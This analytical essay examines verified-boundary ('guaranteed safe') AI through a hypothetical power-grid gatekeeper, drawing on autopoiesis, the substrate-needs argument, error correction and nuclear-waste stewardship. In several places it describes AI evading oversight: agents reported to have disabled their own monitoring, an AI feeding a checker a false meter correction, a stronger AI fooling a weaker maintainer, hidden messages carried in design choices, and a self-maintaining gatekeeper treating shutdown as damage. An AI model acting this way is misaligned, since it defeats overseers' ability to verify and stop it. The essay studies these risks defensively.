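Philosophers of biology disagree about whether a Markov blanket marks a real boundary. The dispute centres on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that anything that persists behaves as if it were keeping its surroundings predictable. The theory uses Markov blankets to say where a living thing ends. In 2022 the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues objected that Markov blankets began as a device for simplifying calculations in statistical models, and that treating one as a physical boundary requires extra philosophical assumptions. A different choice of variables can give a different blanket around the same animal.

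Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) reach a related conclusion from the side of autopoiesis in *Laying down a forking path*. They argue that the free energy principle resembles the theory of autopoiesis only superficially and, as it stands, is in tension with both autopoiesis and enaction. Others had hoped to merge the two theories.

Some defenders reply that every scientific model idealises, and that a blanket in a model can still track a real separation. Others criticise autopoiesis in turn for focusing too much on the inside of the organism. The first reply is fair, but someone still has to show, case by case, that the blanket in the model matches the animal's physical boundary.

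Dalrymple's position avoids much of the dispute. In a comment under Lakin's post, he explains that his boundaries divide up a causal model, not physical space. Something pierces a boundary when it makes the simplified model of a person predict less accurately, by introducing influences the model has no place for. He expects people to help decide which objects the world model contains. A safety specification can stipulate where a person's protected limits lie, as a property register stipulates where a garden ends, without settling what a boundary really is. This requires more upkeep, because the stipulation is only as good as the model.

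### What respect for boundaries leaves out

Another commenter asked about hard cases. Dalrymple replied that encasing somebody's house in concrete while they are inside probably pierces their boundary, because people can normally walk out into the street, but refusing to share a cure does not. He acknowledged that advertising is a weak point in the idea and that protection against psychological harm needs additional rules.

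Destroying all of a person's food sources without touching the person almost surely doesn't violate that person's boundary, so an AI could respect everyone's boundaries and still let everyone starve. Dalrymple concludes that a specification must also include a few positive goals, such as clean water, food and a breathable atmosphere.

The upkeep argument also applies to people. The definition of a boundary, whether for a bacterium, a person or a gatekeeper, doesn't include the supplies that maintain it, so someone has to list them separately. Dalrymple's list is short because people, like algae, make their own complicated parts, but a similar list for the gatekeeper would have to include chip factories.

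Another commenter asks why a virus entering a cell violates its boundary when a nutrient entering does not, if the explanation can't refer to what the cell prefers. Many viruses don't tear the membrane. The cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients, so infiltration can't distinguish the two. Autopoiesis offers an answer, because the cell turns a nutrient into more of itself, whereas a virus uses the cell's ribosomes to make viruses. In Maturana and Varela's terms, the virus makes an autopoietic machine work as an allopoietic one. To apply this test, an AI would need to know how the cell maintains itself, which the statistics don't include.

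A more sceptical commenter doubts that any precise definition of a membrane can be useful and also come close to guaranteeing safety. A narrow definition would leave easy ways to hurt somebody without piercing the membrane, but if the membrane covered everything about a person, other people would pierce it constantly. This objection looks right for membranes used alone, but it is less damaging to Dalrymple's plan, in which they are one part of a longer specification.

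### Where the comparison with cells breaks down

Life on Earth has lasted more than three billion years through replacement. Nearly every cell membrane that has ever existed has failed, and life continued because other cells had already divided. That record shouldn't reassure people who rely on one particular boundary around one dangerous system, where a single failure could be enough to cause the harm the boundary is meant to prevent.

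Cells also evolve, but a boundary that repaired itself would not have to, because Varela and colleagues insist that autopoiesis doesn't require reproduction. If boundaries copied themselves with occasional errors, though, selection would favour the ones that copied fastest, whether or not they still checked anything. Suppose one gatekeeper in a million had a fault that made it skip a check and copy itself 1% faster than the rest. After 1,500 generations, about three-quarters of all gatekeepers would have the fault.

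The most basic difference between a living system and an AI gatekeeper concerns purpose. Maturana and Varela write that an autopoietic machine subordinates every change in itself to maintaining its own organisation. A gatekeeper built that way would treat a new specification, a replacement server or an order to shut down as damage to be repaired. This practical problem is the same whether or not living things have interests or purposes. It is disputed whether a bacterium has interests, and Maturana and Varela deny that living things have purposes, except in an observer's description.

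Maturana and Varela allow that an autopoietic machine can serve as a component of a larger system, if the events that disturb it are regular enough. Brewers use yeast this way, but the yeast makes alcohol only as a by-product of keeping itself alive, and a brewer who wants a different beer may have to get different yeast. The grid company needs to be able to change what its gatekeeper permits whenever the law changes. It could reasonably want a gatekeeper that finds and mends its own faults, perhaps with an AI doing the repairs, but the gatekeeper should stay allopoietic in the sense that its upkeep serves the checking of commands and people outside it can stop both.

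## Whether AI could maintain its own boundary

An AI that maintained the grid company's gatekeeper could patch the gatekeeper's program, repair the proofs afterwards, order memory modules before stocks ran low and notice when a meter began to drift. It would be available at all hours and would not resign. Most of the failure rates in the company's calculations would fall. But the company would have to trust the AI making the repairs, and how much trust that requires depends on which AI it is and who can reject a repair.

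### Who does the repairs

The company built the gatekeeper because nobody could verify the grid's AI. That AI knows the network better than anyone, but if it maintained its own boundary, the company would be trusting it to keep its own restrictions working. One fault in the AI could then produce both a dangerous command and the bad repair that lets the command through.

An AI that maintained its own boundary could weaken it without being hostile. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An AI that maintained its own boundary would get routine instructions about that boundary every day, and could misread them in the same way.

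Programming the AI to always maintain the boundary may not help. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that an AI which keeps rewriting its own code will eventually change or bypass any such program. This assumes the AI can access the program. At present it can't access the gatekeeper, which runs on a separate server, but an AI in charge of repairs would need that access.

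The company could instead give the job to a different, weaker AI, which engineers could test more thoroughly because it would do only maintenance. They would have to trust it to make sound repairs and not be fooled by the stronger AI. Fooling it might be easy, because it would rely on measurements and logs, many of which the stronger AI's commands affect. The two AIs should be different models, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone would also still have to maintain the weaker AI. If it made one repair a day, and one repair in 10,000 opened an unnoticed hole in the boundary, the chance of at least one such hole over ten years would be about 31%.

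It seems safer to let an AI only propose repairs, which a small verified checker and a few people accept or reject. The company has to trust the checker, the specification, the world model, the hardware and those people, but not the AI, so it can use the most capable AI available.

### What a proof checker can reject

Suppose an AI proposes a new version of the gatekeeper's program, along with a proof that the program still releases only commands that meet the existing specification. A sound checker will reject the proof if the new version could release any other command, whether the grid's own AI, a weaker AI or a bribed programmer wrote it.

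*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* argues that, by Rice's theorem, no automatic check can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. It accepts that people can identify some programs as unsafe, but argues that nobody could restrict a self-expanding AI to writing programs that people can classify. A proof checker avoids the first problem by also refusing some harmless updates. As for the second, the grid company needs to restrict only what its server installs, not what the AI writes.

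In the earlier example, suppose nine repairs in ten are changes to code, and the checker rejects all the bad ones. Only about 365 repairs in ten years then escape it, and the chance of a hole falls from 31% to about 4%. The remaining risk comes from repairs that a proof can't settle:

| Repair that an AI proposes | What can reject a bad one |
|---|---|
| A fix to the gatekeeper's program | The proof checker |
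| A new range in the world model | Measurements, but only of conditions that have occurred |
| A correction to a drifting meter | A technician with a second meter |
| A replacement chip | Tests and inspectors |
| A change to the specification | People who know what the rule is for |
| A new proof checker | The old checker in part, and people who read the new one |

The meter is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a meter correctly shows 1,190 megawatts on the line, whose limit is 1,200. The AI reports that the meter reads 5% too high and proposes dividing its readings by 1.05. The gatekeeper then calculates a load of about 1,133 megawatts and releases a command that adds 60. The proof is valid because the calculated total, 1,193, is below the limit, but the line actually carries 1,250. The AI may have lied or made an honest mistake, and the checker can't detect either.

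An old checker can verify that its replacement applies the same rules of logic, but it can't use those rules to prove that they never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. People have to accept the rules on other grounds, as mathematicians do. However, a checker of a few hundred lines of code rarely needs changing.

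The people who approve repairs can fail too. If two engineers receive forty proposals a day and nearly all are sound, they will probably stop reading them carefully. The company could measure this by planting a few bad proposals each month and counting how many the engineers catch.

### The substrate-needs argument

If AI also took over the rest of the upkeep, including the mines, the chip factories and the robots that fit the chips, the boundary would no longer depend on people. Landry argues that such machinery would eventually destroy all life on Earth, whatever its makers wanted. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, and Will Petillo have set it out under the name "substrate-needs convergence", where "substrate" means the material that makes up a machine or a body.

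Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped edit, gives eight premises and a conclusion. In simpler words:

1. No system can completely sense, model and control its surroundings.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. Because of some of these effects, some of its parts will come to promote their own growth more than the AI intended.
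4. Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Protecting the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that best meet their own needs therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines would have a competitive advantage over living things.

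The conclusion is that the machinery will expand until it has destroyed all biological life as a side effect.

Selection in this sense requires no plan. Parts that happen to bring about more parts like themselves become more common. Ellen's *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives the example of toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that makes rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. The parasite reaches its next host when a cat eats the rat. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but doesn't stop it. For the seventh premise, Ellen points out that making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C and that computers run best when very cold. These temperatures would burn or freeze a human body.

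Landry's version adds a barrier between the machines' environment and ours. The barrier would have to stay perfect forever, because a single pinhole could let through something that copies itself without limit. People would be too weak to maintain it, so the machines would have to, but they would have no reason to do so because people could offer them nothing in return.

A commenter replied that this last step only restates the usual alignment problem, that an AI won't care about people unless its makers build it to. That seems right. Petillo offers a version that is harder to dismiss, allowing that the AI may start with goals that suit people but arguing that those goals wouldn't last.

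The argument applies to fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to Petillo's series, limits it to AI systems comprehensive enough to form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems. The grid company's gatekeeper is far from self-sufficient because it depends on imported chips and human technicians.

### Can error correction stop the drift?

One commenter on Ellen's essay argues that an AI could protect its software almost perfectly by keeping many copies of itself that repeatedly compare their entire contents and switch off any copy that has changed. The AI could then expect practically no lasting corruption before the end of the universe.

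Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has discussed the argument with Landry, describes the general principle on the Future of Life Institute podcast. Below a certain error rate, people can combine unreliable processes into a far more reliable one, and Sandberg thinks something similar might happen with AI. Majority voting is a simple case. If each of three copies is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

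$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three copies each err independently 1% of the time, their majority is wrong about 1 time in 3,400. With five copies, it is wrong about 1 time in 100,000. But if each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time. Once each copy's error rate exceeds 50%, adding copies makes the majority wrong more often.

Ellen answers that methods for correcting flipped bits don't carry over to higher-level problems, such as software viruses, false outputs from neural networks or the combined effects of automated factories. This is a good point about anything that is supposed to change, because correcting an error requires a definition of what is correct. For the gatekeeper's program, that is the exact text people approved. An AI that keeps learning has no such original, and comparing copies can't show whether a change they all share is an improvement or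 the start of a problem.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* also warns that error correction selects for harmful changes it cannot detect, because it removes only the ones it can, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria to spread. But a change can spread only if it is copied. If the company installs every gatekeeper from one signed original, an undetected fault in one server stays in that server. The warning applies more strongly to a machine economy that redesigned its own factories, because it could hardly work from fixed originals.

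### The premise about control

Other commenters argue that a superintelligent AI would watch for this kind of drift and correct it, and that one that didn't would be incompetent. Petillo replies that no amount of monitoring would be enough, because the task is impossible. That reply depends on the fifth premise, which several people in the discussion, including Ellen, identify as the crux.

Petillo supports the premise by comparing a tank of gas with three bodies orbiting one another in space. The random movements of the gas molecules average out, so the pressure in the tank is predictable. With the three bodies, small errors in a forecast grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, no AI can predict the consequences of its actions far ahead.

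That rules out long forecasts, but it doesn't rule out control. Suppose an error doubles every day, each day adds one new unit of error, and a controller then measures the total and removes a share c of it. If e is what remains after one correction, what remains after the next is

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1 - c)(2e + 1)$$

If the controller removes 90% of the error each day, the remaining error settles at an eighth of a unit. If it removes only 40%, the error grows by more than a fifth every day without limit. In either case nobody could forecast the system a month ahead, because an error that doubles daily grows about a billionfold in thirty days. The error stays bounded only if the controller removes more than half of it each day, and whether it can do so depends on the particular controller and its sensors.

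Ellen answers that a controller can correct only the effects it can detect and model, whereas selection works through every physical effect the machinery has. This is true, but the controller needs to correct only the effects that endanger people, which may be far fewer. A defender of the argument responds that nobody can list those effects in advance, and cites the Boeing airliner that lost a door in flight after two earlier disasters had led to closer oversight. The case shows that oversight misses things, but not that failures must accumulate. Another commenter points out that engineers run very complicated systems with very low failure rates, partly by building in spare capacity that cancels small errors.

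When a commenter asked for a link to the proof of the fifth premise, Ellen didn't provide one and replied that readers would first have to spend time understanding the argument's overall shape. Petillo takes no position on whether the argument is true, aiming only to show that it is plausible, and says in the discussion that the claim depends on mathematics beyond Petillo's understanding. The premise might be true of some self-sufficient machine economies, but nobody has shown that it is true of all of them.

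The timescale is also uncertain. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. *The convergent dynamic we missed* gives reasons why machines would change faster than living things, such as quicker reproduction and ready-made code, but it doesn't derive the figure. If good error correction stretched 500 years to 500 million, the conclusion could be true without affecting anyone's plans. A barrier also doesn't have to be perfect, since one whose yearly risk keeps falling fast enough may never fail.

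### Fewer repairs by people, fewer chances to refuse

An AI that accepted the argument could avoid the danger by staying dependent on people, for instance by declining to automate some of its own upkeep. Petillo answers that somebody else would then build an AI without the restriction. That is a serious problem for the world, but it gives the grid company no reason to remove the restriction from its own system.

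The company has other reasons to be tempted. Suppose it fills a sealed room with ten years of spare parts and installs a robot to fit them. A strike, a blockade or a technician's resignation could no longer stop the repairs. But nobody would need to enter the room during that time, so nobody would have occasion to notice a problem and refuse to continue. Anyone the boundary depends on might fail to do their part, but they might also refuse to keep it running when it ought to stop.

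Some of these chances to refuse are not worth keeping. A technician who swaps memory modules all day can't tell whether the gatekeeper is enforcing the right rules, so automating that job would remove little oversight. Automating the annual installation of signing keys would remove much more if the people who install them first review what the gatekeeper has approved and can withhold the keys. The company could therefore let AI find faults, write patches and repair proofs. People would stay in charge of the keys, the specification and the decision to renew the AI's permission to act, so the company would still depend on them to turn up.

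## Is guaranteed safe AI an open-ended commitment?

The grid company will need people to install keys and approve new rules for as long as it runs its AI, and it has set no date for stopping. Nuclear engineers faced a similar open-ended commitment half a century ago. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple likens unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous in itself but useful inside an engineered containment vessel.

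In a 1972 speech, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had led reactor development at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, called nuclear energy a Faustian bargain. Nuclear Green (2010), a blog about nuclear power, quotes him as saying that it demands "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people are not used to. The economist Allen Kneese took up the phrase in a statement to the American Atomic Energy Commission. In *The Faustian Bargain*, Kneese warned that large-scale nuclear power would require continuous monitoring and skilled management "essentially forever", even if people used it for only a few decades, and that neglect could bring disaster.

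### What makes a commitment open-ended

An open-ended sociotechnical commitment is a duty of upkeep that has no planned end, requires both machines and institutions, and is dangerous to abandon.

Every part of the definition is needed. A heart operation depends on machines and a hospital, and the surgeons can't safely stop halfway, but it ends the same day. A peace treaty may have no planned end, and abandoning it may start a war, but it has no equipment to wear out. An aircraft fleet depends on equipment, mechanics and inspectors, and it can run with no planned end if the airline keeps replacing old aircraft. But it doesn't meet the definition either, because the airline can stop flying on any day without harming anyone, once all its aircraft have landed.

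A dam is an open-ended commitment because the water remains behind it even if the owner stops maintaining it. Without maintenance, gates jam and debris blocks the spillway, and a flood may then pour over the top and wash the dam away. The owner can end the duty only by first draining the reservoir safely.

Deep repositories for nuclear waste fall outside the definition if they work, because engineers design them so that people can eventually leave them alone. Waste near the surface is harder to leave. Owners of uranium mills cover their tailings, the sandy residue of the ore, and hand them to a government caretaker. The US Energy Department's Office of Legacy Management looks after closed sites, and its *Regulatory Framework* states that the caretaker's licence for one class of tailings sites is indefinite. The office reports in *The Legacy of Environmental Cleanup* (2026) that some of its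 ageing infrastructure is deteriorating faster than expected.

### How a fleet becomes a dam

In its first year, the grid's AI is like an aircraft fleet, because the company could switch it off tonight. By the tenth year, it is more like a dam if new factories depend on the extra 15% of power it lets the lines carry. The upkeep may be the same in both years, but by the tenth, people have built on the expectation that it will continue.

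Kneese thought this kind of reliance mattered when comparing nuclear power with older technology. He rejected the Dutch dikes as a parallel, partly because no large part of humanity depended on them. He also wrote that nobody died when the sea broke through in the 1950s, but the 1953 flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. He preferred the example of Persia's irrigation system, and wrote that its destruction by Tamerlane in the 14th century ended a civilisation.

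Attackers will use ever better AI to look for weaknesses in the gatekeeper, so a boundary that stays exactly as good as it was in 2028 gets weaker relative to the attacks it has to stop. Competition also puts pressure on the grid company to upgrade the AI inside the boundary. If a neighbouring region buys a newer AI and cuts its prices, the company's customers will want the same, and each new AI may strain a boundary that engineers designed for the previous one.

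Dangerous weights can extend the duty beyond the life of the service. Unlike plutonium, which slowly decays, a file lasts as long as people keep copying it accurately. The company can delete its own copies, but that ends the danger only if nobody else has one. Tegmark and Omohundro note that after Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, its weights leaked within a week and spread over a file-sharing network. Nobody can recall such a file. A leaked model becomes less dangerous as defences improve, but somebody has to keep improving them.

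### A bridge to something better

Defenders can reply that nobody needs to maintain a verified boundary for ever. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* limits the approach to a range of AI ability. The range starts with systems that could greatly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, and stops short of systems that could discover and exploit new physics from inside a computer. Within that range, people could use contained AI to secure power grids, software and defences against disease. They could dismantle the boundary once they had something better, such as a reliable way of giving an AI goals that make a container unnecessary.

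Nobody knows how long the bridge has to be. If the chance of a good replacement arriving is 5% in any year, the average wait is 20 years, but there is a 21% chance that it still hasn't arrived after 30. Dalrymple expects the best containers to hold for at least 20 or 30 years, so a long wait could outlast his estimate. AI might also pass the upper end of the range before the replacement is ready. The bridge argument is a good reason to hope that the commitment will end, but it doesn't give the company an end date for its maintenance budget.

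Companies could also retire applications one at a time. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* expects each application to be fairly narrow, and breadth to come from having many separate ones. A firm could then shut down a supply-chain planner without affecting the power grid. This makes each commitment easier to end, but not necessarily the whole practice. If a country runs 200 applications that last ten years each and replaces every one, it retires an average of 20 a year while continuing to run 200.

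In a comment beneath the same reply, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when discussing its feasibility, but as necessary for near-future AI when arguing for its importance. Hatfield-Dodds admits that the two claims often come from different advocates, but the tension also affects how easily the commitment could be ended. A few narrow applications would be easy to withdraw but would offer little protection, while a network large enough to change humanity's prospects would be much harder to do without.

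Defenders make a stronger argument when they point out that other approaches need upkeep too. Developers who rely on testing have to test each new model. A model with good values needs protection from thieves who would retrain it. Dalrymple's "extremist answer" to the question of a good safety case is not to build the AI at all, but even a ban would need inspectors for as long as anyone could break it. So the fact that guaranteed safe AI requires an open-ended commitment is not, by itself, a reason to prefer another approach. The approaches may differ more in what happens when upkeep lapses. If inspectors of a ban stop work for a month, a violator still has to build something dangerous, whereas a powerful AI behind a neglected gatekeeper already exists.

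### What permanence costs

If upkeep costs C a year for ever, and money earns interest at a rate r above inflation, the sum needed today is

$$\frac{C}{1+r} + \frac{C}{(1+r)^2} + \frac{C}{(1+r)^3} + \dots = \frac{C}{r}$$

For a boundary that costs £10 million a year, with interest at 2%, this comes to £500 million. A fund of that size earns £10 million a year, so the company can pay for the boundary from the interest alone. The NRC's rule on decommissioning funds uses the same rate, normally letting owners count on earning up to 2% a year above inflation.

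Of the £500 million, £431 million pays for the first century of upkeep and £69 million pays for all the time after that. On paper, a promise to maintain something for ever therefore costs little more than a promise to maintain it for a hundred years.

The size of the fund depends heavily on the interest rate and on how fast upkeep costs rise. At 1% interest, the fund has to be £1 billion. If interest stays at 2% but upkeep costs rise by g a year above inflation, the fund needed is C/(r − g), which is also £1 billion when g is 1%. If costs rise by 2% or more a year above inflation for ever, no fund is large enough.

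The mill tailings show how this can go wrong. The NRC estimated that surveillance and maintenance at one site would cost $89,438 a year, using 2020 labour rates. At 2% interest, covering that would take a fund of about $4.5 million. The rules set a minimum one-time charge of $250,000 in 1978 dollars, or roughly $1 million in 2020 dollars, which would earn about $20,000 a year. The regulator may charge more for a particular site, and here it would need to. If the charge still falls short, the Energy Department has to cover the difference with money that Congress appropriates each year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Long-Term Federal Management of Uranium Mill Tailings*.

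Even a large enough fund needs honest managers for as long as it lasts, and it can't buy a chip that nobody makes.

### Cheaper proofs and more things to prove

AI is making proofs easier to produce, which should lower C. Ammann notes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI tools to change this. But AI also produces more that needs proof. In the abstract of the same thesis, Ammann (2026) observes that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a team of people once produced in months, and that the ability to check it has not kept up.

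A hypothetical national programme shows how these trends combine. It starts with 100 boundaries, each costing £50,000 a year for proofs and £50,000 for inspections, keys and parts, for a total of £10 million a year. Each year after that, the cost of proofs per boundary falls by 30%, the other costs per boundary stay the same, and the number of boundaries grows by 20%.

| | At the start | After ten years |
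|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 100 | 619 |
| Proofs, per boundary | £50,000 | £1,412 |
| Other upkeep, per boundary | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Total for proofs | £5 million | £0.9 million |
| Total for everything | £10 million | £31.8 million |

Proofs have become almost free, yet the programme costs more than three times as much as before. Cheaper proofs let more organisations afford a boundary, which may be why the programme grew so quickly.

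Reuse can lower some of the remaining costs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that people can use one world model and one specification for many AIs, which spreads the cost and weakens the incentive to skip safety work. If the grid's world model costs £20 million and is used for ten successive AIs, that comes to £2 million per AI. The saving is smaller if the grid changes so much between AIs that engineers have to rewrite half the model. Sharing the model among regions would save more, but one mistake in it could then affect them all.

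### Costs for people outside the boundary

Some costs of a boundary never appear in the company's accounts and fall instead on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call these costs externalities. Ammann wants people to reduce the harmful side effects of AI-enabled research rather than leave outsiders to bear them.

Energy and materials are the most visible dependencies. Copper ore that is 0.5% metal leaves about 199 tonnes of waste for every tonne of copper, and the people who live beside the mine may be thousands of kilometres from the grid that uses it. A wider complaint is that AI safety researchers take plentiful energy, intact supply chains and working institutions for granted, and that they study how AI might destabilise society but seldom how an energy shortage or a failing state would affect AI safeguards. That complaint seems fair, given the list of twelve assumptions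 about power, parts and institutions.

It is less convincing as an objection to boundaries in particular, because the AI uses most of the physical resources. If the gatekeeper's server draws 500 watts and the AI's data centre draws 50 megawatts, the AI draws 100,000 times as much power. Searching for proofs increases the boundary's share of the energy use, but someone who wanted to save energy would still start with the AI.

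Skilled labour is scarcer. If a country has 300 people who can audit a safety specification and the grid company hires 30 of them, a hospital that wants the same kind of audit has to wait or pay more.

The least visible loss is flexibility. An AI might hide a message in its choice among several equally good designs, so Dalrymple would restrict it to problems with one best answer. For the design of a protective mask, he suggests adding perhaps fifty ranked tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one design remains. Somebody has to write and check those rules. Even with them, he estimates that most of the economy's work would not meet this restriction. Patients may wait longer for cures that depend on such work, without ever knowing that a safety rule caused the delay.

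Kneese distrusted attempts to settle such questions by adding up costs and benefits. The benefits of nuclear power were easier to count than its hazards, so they could seem more real, and he knew of no accepted way to weigh harm to people many generations in the future. He thought experts should supply information and elected representatives should decide.

### How much survival justifies

Tegmark and Omohundro answer the worry about cost by asking what survival is worth. They put the world's output in 2023 at $105 trillion and ask whether $1 trillion or $50 trillion would be a reasonable price. At 2% interest, $1 trillion would pay for $20 billion of upkeep a year forever, and $50 trillion would pay for $1 trillion a year, a little under 1% of the world's 2023 output.

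These figures make even an expensive network of boundaries look affordable, provided that it works and that nothing cheaper would. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no other approach will work. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has only finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how.

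This is a reason to want proofs about software. But a proof that exists may be too long for anyone to find, and mathematics can't ensure that inspectors turn up. The value of survival also doesn't determine where the next trillion should go. If spending it on gatekeepers would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and spending it on pandemic defences would cut the risk by two, people who care about survival should fund the defences first.

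The value of survival doesn't determine who should pay, either. Tegmark and Omohundro propose networks of provable contracts that make all participants bear the costs they impose on others. Such a contract could charge the grid company for the waste beside the copper mine. But it could cover only harms that somebody had measured and written into it, and people born in 2090 can't negotiate its terms.

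### Four ways out

The company can plan how to end its commitment before it makes one. Each exit has its own conditions:

| Exit | What it requires | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | Something else that can carry the load, and an account of every copy of the weights | Any stolen copy |
| Failing closed | A safe state without the AI, and a block that nobody can bypass | People who relied on the service |
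| Transfer to a new maintainer | Skills, money, working keys and legal authority | The whole duty, in other hands |
| A design that needs less upkeep | A simpler device that can do the job, with a proof about what it does | A smaller duty |

Retiring the AI takes time once people rely on it. The company could build new lines until the backup controller can deliver the extra 15% by itself. If it adds three percentage points of capacity a year, it has to maintain the boundary for five years after it decides to retire the AI.

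Failing closed is the only exit that still works when nobody is left to make the decision. If a guarantee expires every week, the AI will stop even if the company has gone bankrupt. This is a good exit in the first year, but by the tenth it is a bad one because it would cause rationing without warning.

A transfer passes the duty to another organisation. For a commercial tailings site, the NRC has to accept a plan for long-term surveillance before it ends the mill owner's licence and the government caretaker takes over. This can be very slow. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Energy Department had received 6 of 29 such sites by 2020 and expected the other 23 by 2048. A new maintainer of the gatekeeper would need the proofs, the world model and somebody who understood them. It would also have to replace every signing key, because the old company might have kept copies.

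The most attractive way out of an open-ended commitment, where possible, is a design that needs less upkeep. Dalrymple describes a contained AI that produces software, perhaps with some small neural networks that each do one thing, and proves that the software meets its specification. People then take the software out of the container and use it without the AI. The grid company could have its AI design a better controller, install that, and delete the AI. The controller would still need power, accurate meters and an up-to-date model, but the company would no longer have to guard a powerful AI. This works only if the controller stays suitable for years. If the grid changes so fast that the company needs a new design every month, it has to keep the AI.

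A better design also has to reach the people who need it. Nuclear Green argues that molten-salt reactors, which Weinberg's laboratory had developed, may already have made his Faustian bargain obsolete when he described it. Half a century later, nearly all the world's power reactors still use other designs, and a new reactor wouldn't by itself remove the old ones' waste.

Kneese wanted Congress to decide openly about nuclear power while the country could still limit its dependence. An energy regulator could similarly require the company to choose an exit, and show that it works, before the first new factory connects to the AI's extra grid capacity.
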